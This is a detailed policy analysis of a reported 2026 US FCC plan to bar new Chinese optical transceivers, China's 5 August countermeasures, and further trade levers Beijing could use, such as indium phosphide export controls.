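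The comparison with Huawei is weaker in other ways. A technician can swap a transceiver in moments, while replacing Huawei's equipment often meant rebuilding part of a mobile network. With transceivers, the difficulty would be finding enough replacements. A ban would also come rather late to keep Chinese modules from becoming embedded, since Chinese companies already supply most of the fast modules in American data centers.

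Another argument for restrictions, which doesn't depend on tampering, is that the modules give China leverage. In May, the Foundation for American Innovation called them a hidden point of leverage. It said that a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, and that energy companies and telecom operators rely on them too. The Pentagon had similar worries about the suppliers, and in October 2025 Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg recommended adding Innolight and Eoptolink to the list of Chinese military companies.

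Two makers of networking equipment, speaking anonymously to Fierce Network, guessed that the administration's real aim was to remove such a chokepoint. This is a better case for a ban than the fear of data theft, because Beijing could exploit the dependence by ordering a stop to shipments, without any secret code. The law behind the Covered List also seems broad enough to support this case, since one ground for listing equipment is simply that it poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

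The main reply to concerns about cost came from Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, who told Reuters that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go" as the buildout grows. By this reasoning, a shortage of other suppliers is a reason to start early, because each new cluster increases dependence on Chinese devices. Banning only new models would also spread the disruption over several years. Mahapatra thought this compromise might be lenient enough to quiet the big cloud companies' objections.

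### Who could replace the Chinese modules

Other manufacturers could not quickly replace the Chinese suppliers. Cignal AI estimates that the Chinese companies Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine took 51% of worldwide revenue from datacom optical components in the first quarter of 2026, or about $3.9 billion. Analysts cited by Caixin Global (2026) thought that non-Chinese makers could meet only 20% to 30% of demand if the Chinese ones lost access to the American market.

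Coherent and Lumentum are much stronger in lasers than in finished modules. Some of Coherent's factories are in China. Lumentum left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that assembles optics for Nvidia and others, could expand, but it has told investors that shortages are already keeping its shipments below demand. Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet would need years to replace the three Chinese companies' output.

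According to Cignal AI, the hardest part to expand is the capacity to assemble modules, test them and get customers to approve them. Makers have to align tiny optical parts precisely and still get enough working modules from each batch. Cloud companies then test a new supplier's modules before installing thousands of them in a cluster. Counterpoint Research compares Innolight to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, because Innolight's advantage now lies more in manufacturing at scale than in cheap labor.

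Modules were in short supply even with Chinese suppliers in the market. McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* forecasts that production of 800G transceivers will fall 40% to 60% short of demand through 2027, and that supply of 1.6T modules will fall 30% to 40% short through 2029. Cloud companies have responded by moving from two or three suppliers to between five and seven, according to the research firm LightCounting, as reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*. Coherent and Lumentum were also growing faster. Some diversification was therefore happening without a ban, although Innolight and Eoptolink were growing quickly too.

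Counterpoint Research warns that a missing batch of transceivers could leave billions of dollars' worth of AI chips idle and delay new clusters by several quarters. Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro expected any disruption to raise prices sharply for everyone who buys transceivers, including telecom operators. In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*, he called this "a terrible time" to restrict data-center parts.

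Smaller buyers would probably suffer most. Amazon or Microsoft can sign long contracts directly with manufacturers, while regional data centers and ordinary companies often buy cheaper Chinese modules through distributors. Mahapatra advised them to act before the FCC published a rule and secure supplies for everything they planned to build through 2028. If many buyers followed that advice, the report of a ban alone could worsen the shortage.

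The measure Reuters described would leave existing Chinese transceiver models on sale, so the harm would build up as those models aged. Cignal AI expects the next generation, at 3.2 terabits per second, to enter production in 2028, with Innolight among its leading makers. In the direst forecast, an anonymous equipment maker told Fierce Network that a ban would "effectively halt" the building of data centers in the United States. That might be true if all Chinese transceivers disappeared at once, but it exaggerates the effect of the reported measure.

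Moving production to the United States would take even longer. The two equipment makers thought a rush job would take two to three years and moving the whole supply chain could take five to ten. Most of the skilled workers and many of the parts suppliers are in Southeast Asia. One of the companies said customers expected to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expected the difference to be closer to 25%. Both companies wanted subsidies or guaranteed buyers rather than tariffs.

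Even companies that should gain from a ban have reasons to be cautious. Cignal AI argues that American optics companies would rather sell high-margin lasers than assemble modules, and that contract manufacturers will invest heavily only if they trust Washington not to reverse the policy six months later. The administration's record on Chinese technology since the Busan truce gave them little reason for that trust.

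### Factories outside China

Reuters did not specify what would make a transceiver Chinese, and Chinese makers have been adding capacity in Indonesia and Thailand. Cignal AI asks whether a module would count as Chinese if Innolight assembled it in Malaysia with a Marvell processor and Lumentum optics, then sold it under its TeraHop brand. An Innolight module that Cisco sells under its own name would also be hard to classify.

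The Guancha commentary sets out how the answer would depend on the wording of the Covered List entry:

| What the entry covers | An Innolight module from Thailand | An American company's module from Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers produced in China | Might escape, depending on how the FCC defines production | Would normally escape |
| Transceivers from named Chinese companies | Barred, because the entry would cover subsidiaries | Would escape |
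| All foreign-produced transceivers | Barred without a conditional approval | Barred without a conditional approval |

The Guancha commentary gives good reasons to doubt Cignal AI's view that companies could easily get around any rule based on country of origin. Customs law often assigns a product to the last country where a factory substantially transformed it, but the FCC doesn't generally follow that rule. It may consider who designed the device, who controls the firmware and where the important production steps happen. Under its existing guidance, a device can have more than one producer, and relabeling it generally makes no difference. Companies might therefore not avoid such a rule by moving only final assembly to Thailand.

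Cignal AI thought the Reuters story hinted at a rule based on which company made the transceivers, while according to the Guancha commentary it pointed to a listing of all foreign-produced transceivers. The reported design fits the commentary's reading better, but the practical result could be close to what Cignal AI expected. If Washington barred every foreign module and then exempted the non-Chinese suppliers, modules from Innolight's Thai factories would still be barred. US security officials would decide each exemption, including those for American companies with factories abroad.

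Parts inside the modules raised a similar problem. One equipment maker quoted by Fierce Network said a ban on lasers would be very different from a ban on finished modules, because most lasers "come through China". Cignal AI says that most high-end lasers come from factories outside China, though much of the packaging and many simpler parts are Chinese. Either way, a rule on components could hurt Coherent and Lumentum as well as their Chinese rivals. TrendForce, in a note carried by the trade site I-Connect007, listed other open questions, including what "new models" means and whether there will be a transition period. It considered talk of a comprehensive ban premature.

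An order the FCC adopted in July made the choice of wording more important. It denies authorization to new devices that contain certain "logic-bearing" components made by a company on the Covered List. The term covers roughly any hardware that processes, stores or transmits digital data. Fierce Network reported that the order gave optical transceivers as an example. The Guancha commentary says the examples came mainly from outside commenters, but most fast modules would probably meet the definition anyway. Neither Innolight nor Eoptolink was on the Covered List, so the order didn't yet affect them. If the FCC named them on the list, it could also refuse to authorize a new American switch that contained one of their modules.

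### Investors and companies react

Chinese markets had already closed when the story came out, so Chinese suppliers' shares did not fall until Wednesday 5 August. Innolight dropped by as much as 16% during the day according to the South China Morning Post, or 14% according to Bloomberg, both cited by The Next Web. Caixin Global put the fall at 13%. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) put the suppliers' loss in market value at US$19.1 billion. Innolight alone could account for nearly all of that, since it had recently been worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and 13% of 1 trillion yuan is roughly US$19 billion.

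The Chinese companies said little. Innolight told investors that the FCC had issued no relevant document. Eoptolink said it was monitoring the situation and couldn't verify the report, and TFC, which makes optical components, said it was assessing the possible impact, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Innolight's statement was accurate, but it didn't deny that the FCC was working on a ban.

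Both big module makers had reason to reassure investors, because Innolight had raised HK$53.4 billion in a Hong Kong share offering earlier in 2026 and Eoptolink was planning its own. Their business was still very strong. Innolight's first-quarter revenue had nearly tripled from a year earlier to 19.5 billion yuan, and it had enough orders to last through the end of 2026, according to Caixin Global.

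## 4 to 6 August 2026: what Beijing said and what it did

Chinese officials commented on the draft ban three times between 4 and 6 August. Only the embassy's comment to Reuters on 4 August contained a threat, which was conditional. On 5 August Beijing announced five countermeasures against the United States, but cited earlier American restrictions as the reason.

### Three comments on the draft ban

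The embassy in Washington told Reuters that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused "material harm" to its interests. It didn't say what those measures might be.

The next day Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry what specific measures China would take to protect its companies, and the BBC asked something similar. The questions also covered US plans for price floors and tariffs on polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 5, 2026* (2026), Lin accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and using state power against Chinese companies. Lin added that shutting out foreign competitors wouldn't strengthen American industry and that the US move helped nobody, including American companies and consumers. Asked about specific measures, Lin said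 only that China would keep protecting its businesses' lawful rights and interests.

On 6 August the embassy gave almost the same answer as Lin to the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. *US actions seriously impede normal economic, trade exchanges* (2026) quotes the embassy as saying that American actions "impede" normal trade, where Lin's English text has "disrupts". The small differences look like the result of translating one Chinese text twice. Within two days the embassy had replaced its own wording with the ministry's and dropped the conditional threat.

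Xinhua published MOFCOM's explanation of the countermeasures, with a warning of more to come, at 16:15 Beijing time on 5 August. The Foreign Ministry posted Lin's answer at 19:01. By then MOFCOM, which runs China's export controls, had made a firmer threat than the embassy's, and diplomats had little reason to add another. That is a more likely explanation for Lin's answer than a retreat.

### What "material harm" would mean

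In ordinary usage, material harm is real and large enough to matter. The embassy didn't say how much harm would count or who would have to suffer it, so Beijing would decide whether harm was material.

An unpublished draft could hardly meet the condition, since the FCC might still change or shelve it. Chinese optical suppliers lost about US$19 billion in market value on 5 August, but investors were reacting to a news story. Even if the FCC published the draft, it might do little harm until American customers moved to newer models. The harm could eventually be severe for Innolight, which earns more than 60% of its revenue in the United States.

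The wording therefore left Beijing free to retaliate on the day the FCC published a ban, wait until sales fell, or do nothing if the final rule was mild. This was useful because Beijing didn't know what the FCC would publish.

### The same words on other occasions

"All necessary measures" is a stock phrase. Lin also used it in August about American sanctions on trade with Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Beijing used it on 27 July in response to a threat to penalize Chinese AI companies for allegedly training their models on the outputs of American models. Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* (2026) contrasted this with China's subdued protest the same day against new American tariffs.

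China had given similar warnings about the FCC but took no countermeasures over them until August 2026. It called the drone ban discriminatory in December 2025 (CBS News' *FCC banning new foreign-made drones, a move China calls "discriminatory"*), and MOFCOM warned of necessary measures. MOFCOM repeated that warning in May 2026 over testing labs. The embassy had been milder still, telling the Financial Times in May that China had stated its "firm opposition" to the drone and router bans and that Washington was "well aware" of its position (Financial Times' *US communications regulator targets Chinese tech for security risks*).

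China retaliated sooner when MOFCOM threatened "countermeasures". Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026) reports that on 13 June the ministry promised "resolute and forceful" countermeasures over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It acted nine days later. The ministry used similar words about the robot and inverter bans on 30 July, six days before the August package.

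But Beijing's wording is an unreliable guide to its actions. On 1 August MOFCOM promised only "necessary measures" over the forced-labor listings, and it retaliated four days later. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), an analysis of the package by CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, quotes the MOFCOM statement.

In each of the cases where China retaliated, Washington had already published the measure. The embassy's comment was therefore weak evidence that China would retaliate against a draft.

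### The package of 5 August

MOFCOM announced four of the five countermeasures, and China's certification regulator announced the suspension of factory inspections. All five took effect the same day.

| Countermeasure | Legal basis | Closest American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter licensing of drone-related exports to the United States (Announcement 34) | Export Control Law and dual-use regulations | FCC ban on new foreign drones |
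| Suspension of factory inspections by certification bodies in the United States | Certification and accreditation regulations | FCC limits on Chinese testing labs |
| Ban on dealings with Compliance Testing, LLC (Order 3) | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | FCC measures generally |
| Investigation of imported printing and copying equipment (Announcement 33) | Foreign Trade Law | FCC bans on foreign equipment |
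| Ban on dealings with six other American organizations (Order 2) | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Forced-labor listings of 31 July |

In CISTEC's translations, only the two orders mention American measures. The drone announcement cites national security and nonproliferation, and the printer announcement cites a possible risk to national security. MOFCOM linked all five measures to the United States in a separate question-and-answer statement, but did not match each one to a particular American action. The table's pairings for the other three measures are therefore inferences from their subject matter.

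### Drone parts

Chinese exporters already needed licenses to ship the drones, key components and technology on China's dual-use control list. An exporter with a sound internal compliance system can normally get a general license, which covers repeated shipments for up to three years. Announcement 34 says such conveniences no longer apply to exports to the United States and officials will review each case strictly. CISTEC takes this to mean that every export will need its own license.

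The measure only makes licenses harder to get for items that China already controlled, according to The Standard's *China targets US firms and drone exports after FCC Xinjiang actions*, a Reuters story. It isn't a ban, so its effect depends on how long officials take to decide on applications and how often they refuse them. The announcement sets no deadline and no criteria for refusal, so Beijing can tighten or relax the policy without publishing anything new.

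The FCC had already shut new foreign drones out of the American market, but *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*, from the newsletter chinatechbite, argues that the real targets of China's export restrictions are the high-performance components and technologies that the United States still needs. The FCC's ban was meant to help American drone makers, but many of them depend on Chinese parts. They could still buy older models of foreign components after the ban on new ones, but Announcement 34 makes some of those harder to get too. The trade journalist McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, noted that manufacturers were already adapting to changing American rules.

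The June countermeasures had cut off ten named American entities from all Chinese dual-use items. Announcement 34 affects every American buyer but covers only drone-related goods, and a license remains possible.

### Factory inspections

China requires 106 products in 17 categories to have China Compulsory Certification (CCC) before companies may sell them there. A Chinese certification body issues the certificate and must then check regularly that the factory still makes the product to the approved standard. Chinese bodies had hired certification bodies in the United States to do these checks at some factories, and the regulator suspended that practice.

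Wu and Leung (2026) report for the Associated Press in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’* that American manufacturers of certified electronics will have to use auditors based outside the United States or other approved non-American bodies. CISTEC expects higher costs and possible delays for goods that American factories ship to China. Existing certificates remain valid, but a manufacturer that can't arrange an inspection could have trouble keeping its certificate.

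The suspension closely resembles the FCC's April proposal on Chinese labs, which would stop recognizing labs because of the country they are in. It applies to certification bodies located in the United States, whoever owns them. But the Chinese measure affects only one stage of certification, and for a much smaller flow of goods, since labs in China test most electronics for the American market.

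A weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen government trade center gives a different explanation. It presents the suspension as a response to the robot and inverter bans and says the suspension will stop Americans from using site visits to collect sensitive data on inverter firmware and supply chains. The claim about site visits makes little sense if the factories are American, as the Associated Press and CISTEC both assume. The bulletin's claim that the suspension raises certification costs for American brands is more convincing.

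### A testing company in Arizona

Order 3 placed Compliance Testing, LLC, of Mesa, Arizona, on the countermeasures list. The company tests wireless devices, electronics and telecommunications equipment against technical and regulatory standards. MOFCOM accused it of helping the FCC carry out measures that harmed China, but didn't specify in the order what the company did.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in 2021, lets the government list people and organizations that help make or carry out discriminatory measures against China. Another article extends this to anyone who assists or supports acts that harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The government can then refuse them visas, freeze their property in China, forbid dealings with them or take other steps. Order 3 uses only the ban on dealings, which applies to organizations and individuals in China. However,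 CISTEC notes that foreign companies that ignore a countermeasure can also face penalties, such as exclusion from government contracts.

Chinese manufacturers must now take their devices to another lab, which is a minor inconvenience for most of them. The loss of business could be serious for Compliance Testing if it had many Chinese customers, but MOFCOM gave no figures.

Some English reports made the measure sound much bigger than it was. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) said Beijing had listed "US compliance testing companies", in the plural. The company's Chinese name in the order can read like a general description, but the order also gives its English name and street address. Cory Combs, head of supply-chain research at the consultancy Trivium China, warned about this mistranslation on the Trivium China Podcast. Combs didn't think Beijing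 was systematically targeting testing companies, but worried that compliance work could become a battleground. This work matters because trade in regulated goods depends on someone being able to check a factory in the other country.

McCarthy's CNN report, *China hits US with sanctions, drone export curbs ahead of Xi visit*, linked the listing to the robot and inverter bans. The order itself refers more generally to the FCC's recent series of measures against China.

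### Printers and copiers

Announcement 33 opened what MOFCOM called China's first national security investigation under the Foreign Trade Law. It covers imported office equipment that can print and copy, if it contains "foreign system software". MOFCOM defines this as drivers or embedded software that a foreign person or entity develops, tests or maintains. That definition would include the firmware in almost any foreign-brand copier.

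The investigation has no immediate effect on importers. Interested parties have 30 days to comment on the decision to investigate and on the procedure. Officials may send questionnaires, hold hearings and visit sites. They have 12 months to finish, or longer in special circumstances, and may then issue a report or a ruling. The Foreign Trade Law allows import restrictions or bans on national security grounds, though MOFCOM didn't say whether it was considering any.

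The security concern is plausible because office copiers handle confidential documents, connect to internal networks and often store copies of what they scan. This makes them more useful for stealing information than optical transceivers, which store almost nothing. But MOFCOM will also examine how well Chinese manufacturers could meet domestic demand and how imports have affected them. The American determination on drones similarly combined security concerns with a wish to build up domestic industry.

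Like the FCC's recent bans, the investigation names no country or company. Combs mentioned the American companies HP and Xerox as possible targets, along with the Japanese makers Canon, Ricoh, Kyocera and Konica. CISTEC told Japanese exporters that the investigation might cover them. Beijing presented it as retaliation against Washington, but it could harm Japanese companies as much as American ones. MOFCOM had complained a week earlier that the FCC was using neutral rules to hide discrimination, and much the same objection could be made to MOFCOM's own investigation.

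### Six organizations in the forced-labor supply chain

Order 2 applied the same ban on dealings to Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, Altana Technologies, the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), Verité Group and Human Rights in China. MOFCOM accused them of supporting illegal American sanctions related to Xinjiang. The order was a response to the US adding 43 Chinese companies to its forced-labor list on 31 July.

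The law firm Steptoe describes the six as part of the supply chain for enforcement and says Beijing didn't choose them at random. An importer needs evidence to overturn the presumption that a listed company's goods involve forced labor. Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir can test where cotton was grown, Altana maps supply chains, and the RBA runs a factory audit program. Without cooperation from people in China, they will find it much harder to collect samples and documents and conduct interviews there.

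The RBA listing probably has the widest effect. Its members share a code of conduct and rely on its audits instead of each inspecting the same factory. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) warns that the listing could have significant consequences for a wide range of multinational companies. According to Steptoe, European rules on supply-chain checks increasingly rely on these audits, so the listing could affect companies that sell nothing in the United States.

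Combs said the order effectively makes it harder for foreign companies to comply with American law. It could also hurt Chinese exporters. A supplier in eastern China that has never bought anything from Xinjiang may now struggle to prove it, and an American buyer who can't get proof may switch to a supplier in another country.

The orders against the six organizations and Compliance Testing don't freeze assets or ban travel. But new rules that took effect on 15 September require Chinese border authorities to refuse visas or entry to foreigners who are subject to countermeasures. The Shenzhen bulletin advised companies to check whether visiting foreign executives and technical advisers worked for a listed organization, which suggests that those organizations' staff could have trouble entering China.

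### What the package responded to

The evidence strongly suggests that the package had other causes and was not retaliation for the draft ban, even though it came out a day after the Reuters story.

In its explanation, MOFCOM listed the FCC's measures one by one, from telecom operations to robots and inverters, and then the forced-labor listings. It didn't mention optical transceivers or data centers. It also left out other US actions that McCarthy noted from the preceding weeks, when Washington sanctioned shipping operators over Iranian fuel, imposed new tariffs and threatened Chinese AI companies.

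The timing also makes the draft ban an unlikely cause of the package. The Reuters story appeared after Chinese markets had closed on 4 August, and MOFCOM announced the package soon after 4 p.m. the next day. Beijing would have had about 25 hours at most to choose seven targets, prepare measures under four sets of laws and coordinate two agencies. The national body that coordinates China's response to foreign sanctions also had to approve both orders. Governments can act that fast if they have already made plans, but those plans would predate the story. MOFCOM had threatened retaliation over the robot and inverter bans on 30 July and over the forced-labor listings on 1 August.

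Later Chinese statements fit this account. Lin's answer on transceivers, which appeared that evening, didn't mention the new countermeasures, although Reuters had asked what specific measures China would take. On 30 October, after the FCC approved a ban on Chinese testing labs starting in December 2028, MOFCOM said China had already taken countermeasures against "previous restrictions", according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026).

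Trivium described MOFCOM's openness about its reasons as rare. Beijing presented many earlier export controls purely as security policy, even when they closely followed an American move. But MOFCOM had been almost as direct in June, when it said that its export ban on ten American entities was partly a response to the Pentagon list (Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026)).

The package was in one sense a response to the draft ban, because it came with a warning. At the end of its statement, as published by Xinhua, MOFCOM said that China would take further countermeasures if the United States insisted on introducing new restrictions, which would plainly include a ban on new Chinese transceivers.

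This warning was stronger than the embassy's because it made retaliation depend only on a new American restriction, not on material harm. Under MOFCOM's wording, China could respond as soon as the FCC published a transceiver ban, even if Innolight's sales hadn't yet fallen. MOFCOM had also just shown that it would act against the FCC, after eight months of only protesting. MOFCOM still didn't say what it would do or how quickly.

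Andrew Polk, Trivium's co-founder, suggested on the podcast that Beijing may have wanted to prevent the data-center ban because exports of data-center components had become important to the Chinese economy. Combs agreed that this made sense. Neither offered evidence from inside the Chinese government. Beijing did have reason to worry about such a ban before August, since Reuters had reported in February that Washington was holding back a rule on Chinese data-center equipment.

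Two sources told Martina and Alper of Reuters that Chinese officials had also tried to talk to the FCC and that the agency had rebuffed them. If so, the countermeasures may have been partly an attempt to get the White House's attention.

How well that could work depends on who was behind the FCC's campaign. Polk had heard that parts of the US government were looking for ways to pressure China without the White House noticing. In that case, a complaint naming the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security might persuade Trump's advisers to restrain them. But US officials told Martina and Alper that the FCC's actions had the White House's approval, and that the agency avoided naming China partly so as not to anger Beijing. The second account is better supported, because the White House had convened the agencies that decided on the drone and router bans.

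On 6 August, China's internet regulator announced a security review of products from Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) cited the need to protect critical infrastructure and did not mention any American measure. Combs thought the review was probably separate from the package and compared it to China's 2023 review of the memory-chip maker Micron. China did not officially link the review to the draft ban either, so the review shouldn't count as a response to the Reuters story.

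### How much the package hurt

MOFCOM described its countermeasures as "restrained" on the whole. The regulatory news service MLex called them a "broad retaliation" in *China deploys multiple regulatory tools in broad retaliation against US* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, because Beijing used an unusual variety of legal tools but applied each of them narrowly. It listed seven organizations, made licenses harder to get for one group of products, suspended one kind of inspection and opened an investigation that might not result in any action. It did not change its controls on rare earths.

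A managing director at the consultancy Ankura China told Reuters that Beijing and Washington were both still choosing targeted measures over sweeping ones. Polk called the drone controls and the printer investigation "pretty tame". Combs agreed, but took the bans on dealings more seriously, because China would probably keep them for as long as the American sanctions lasted. Investigations are easier to give up in negotiations, and Beijing has often dropped them once a dispute eased.

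A ban on dealings with the RBA may also badly disrupt one company without affecting its competitor at all, whereas a tariff hits every importer of a product. Polk thought Beijing had once hoped that harmed companies would lobby the White House on its behalf, but had since learned that this didn't work. Combs pointed out that Beijing could have targeted every company that publicly works with the RBA and chose not to.

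These judgments date from the first days after the announcement. The drone controls are the hardest part to assess. American drone makers will mainly face more paperwork if officials approve most licenses after a short delay, but the controls could become the most damaging measure in the package if officials quietly refuse them, and outsiders might take months to notice the refusals.

Beijing's few targeted countermeasures were mild enough to preserve the truce before Xi's planned visit in September, but their mildness also made them less likely to deter the FCC. Chris McGuire, a former Biden White House official, told Martina and Alper that the American campaign would not suddenly stop because China had responded. David Feith, a former National Security Council official under Trump, noted that the administration had continued with its FCC measures even while preparing for a summit.

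## What more Beijing could withhold, and what it would cost China

China has stronger measures available than those it took on 5 August. It could hold back minerals that laser makers need, restrict exports of transceivers, act against American optical companies operating in China, or keep more American chips out of Chinese data centers. By early December 2026 Beijing had announced none of these in answer to the draft ban. Chinese law and past practice make them plausible, but most would also hurt Chinese companies.

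### The mineral controls

MOFCOM already controls exports of most of the minerals that matter for optics and chips. An exporter usually needs a license and has to tell officials who will use the material and for what. As with drone parts, officials can tighten the controls by taking longer to process applications. Some controls also ban shipments to a particular country or type of buyer.

| Control | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
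|---|---|---|
| Licensing, August 2023 | Gallium and germanium | In force |
| Ban on exports to the United States, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports to US military users or for military use, December 2024 | All dual-use items | In force |
| Licensing, February 2025 | Indium phosphide, some related chemicals and production technology | In force |
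| Licensing, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Under the Busan truce, China suspended the two sets of controls for about a year, until November 2026. On 9 November, a day before the October 2025 controls would have returned, MOFCOM extended their suspension by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as part of a broader extension while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) described it as a reminder that Beijing decides whether the controls return.

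MOFCOM extended the other suspension on 24 November. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) saw the extension as a sign of goodwill. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that it was for only two months and left the general licensing rules in place, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

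Beijing could therefore bring back both sets of controls by letting the suspensions lapse in January. It wouldn't need to issue a new rule or mention transceivers. American buyers would lose legal access to Chinese gallium and germanium at once, though their stockpiles would delay the effect.

Controls on gallium, germanium and erbium would be a poorly aimed response to a ban on one component, because the damage would spread well beyond data centers. Gallium is used in the lasers for some very short links, but also in radar and phone chips. Germanium is used in light detectors and the glass core of optical fiber, but also in night-vision equipment. Erbium, one of the five rare earths in the suspended controls, amplifies light in long-distance cables and has little use inside a data center.

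### Indium phosphide

Withholding indium phosphide would be much more targeted. Manufacturers build the EML and CW lasers in fast transceivers on this crystal and have no practical substitute for it. China began requiring export licenses for it in February 2025 and did not suspend that requirement after the Busan meeting.

AXT's experience suggests that a halt in export permits could reduce its sales within one quarter. The American company makes its indium phosphide wafers in China, and its Chinese subsidiary received no export permits until late June 2025. Its indium phosphide revenue was $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. It reached $13.1 million in the next quarter, after the first permits. A halt would probably affect data centers some months later, as laser makers used up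 their stocks.

The market has little spare supply to cover a halt. AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide wafers (Chen and Mo, 2026, *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*), and Sumitomo reportedly uses much of its own output. The price of a six-inch wafer had risen 250% to $5,000 since the controls began. Industry estimates cited in *The Material Crunch* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) put 2026 demand at 2.6 to 3 million two-inch-equivalent wafers, against effective capacity of about 750,000.

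The American laser makers Coherent and Lumentum would be hurt first, along with the Taiwanese companies VPEC and LandMark, which AXT's permit delays had already disrupted. Jutta Meier, chief executive of the British wafer maker IQE, called access to indium phosphide a main risk for the industry and warned that withdrawing export licenses would affect IQE too, according to Wallstreetcn's *磷化铟，再发预警*.

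Washington raised the problem before the May summit in Beijing. Chen and Mo reported that Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined Trump's business delegation partly to discuss the delays. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told them that Beijing was developing a "materials chokepoint" toolkit, which would let it slow the optical industry without blocking finished products.

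But Beijing was loosening this control in 2026. It began approving a new batch of exports in late May, although suppliers thought the relief too small to end the shortage (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). On 28 August, more than three weeks after the Reuters story about transceivers, Liu (2026) reported in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* that suppliers had seen some further easing of controls on wafer materials. Slower permits would have been an easy way for Beijing to punish the United States quietly for the draft ban.

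### Stopping the transceivers

MOFCOM could put fast transceivers on its dual-use control list and then refuse licenses for shipments to the United States. The controls could take effect the day they are announced. American cloud companies would lose access to existing models as well as new ones, so the shock would be much greater than under the draft ban.

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American lobby group, warned that AI chips could sit unused for lack of transceivers, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), another Reuters story. He was arguing against the FCC's plan, but his warning applies better to a complete halt in Chinese exports.

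A rule on exports from China would not cover most of Innolight's production. Yicai's *“禁令”传闻下的光模块巨震* (2026), citing the company's Hong Kong prospectus, puts its 2025 capacity at about 19.9 million modules a year abroad and 8.2 million in mainland China. By the first quarter of 2026, its foreign capacity was about five times its Chinese capacity. To stop shipments from Innolight's Thai factory, Beijing would have to cut off the factory's supply of parts and equipment from China, claim authority over products made abroad as it did with rare earths in October 2025, or order the company to stop selling.

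Any of these would badly damage one of China's most successful exporters. Innolight earned roughly 90% of its 2025 revenue outside China (about 34.6 billion of 38.2 billion yuan), and Eoptolink earned 96%. Some of that revenue comes from countries other than the United States, but North American cloud companies buy a considerable share of what the leading Chinese makers ship, and Chinese customers would struggle to replace them quickly.

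An export stop would also give American competitors the business that a US ban was supposed to bring them. On the day of the August report, Coherent's shares rose 12.4% and Lumentum's 8.9%, according to Tom's Hardware. JPMorgan estimated that restrictions could create an opportunity on the order of $10 billion for American suppliers, Yicai reported. Those suppliers would struggle to meet demand at first, but they could invest with more confidence because customers would no longer trust Chinese deliveries.

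Chinese state media have cited American dependence as an argument against the ban but have not threatened to cut off supply. Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) argued that US companies couldn't quickly replace Chinese modules. In November, Global Times' *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026) said American technology companies were often among the first to suffer when supply chains were disrupted. Both arguments depend on China being a reliable seller, so a Chinese export ban would undermine them.

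### American optical companies in China

Beijing could instead target individual American companies. It could ban dealings with them under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as it did with the testing company in Arizona, or open an antitrust or security investigation. A ban could apply immediately, while an investigation might take months.

AXT is the most exposed because its manufacturing is in China. Its Beijing subsidiary, Tongmei, agreed in October to raise between $285 million and $545 million for expansion, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei*. But shutting Tongmei would also hurt Chinese laser makers, whose wafer purchases helped push China above half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter.

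Withholding only AXT's export permits would spare those customers. Sales within China need no license, which AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, called an advantage in Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. Blocking exports could even give Chinese laser makers more wafers. AXT was rationing all its customers, so it would easily find buyers in China for wafers it couldn't export.

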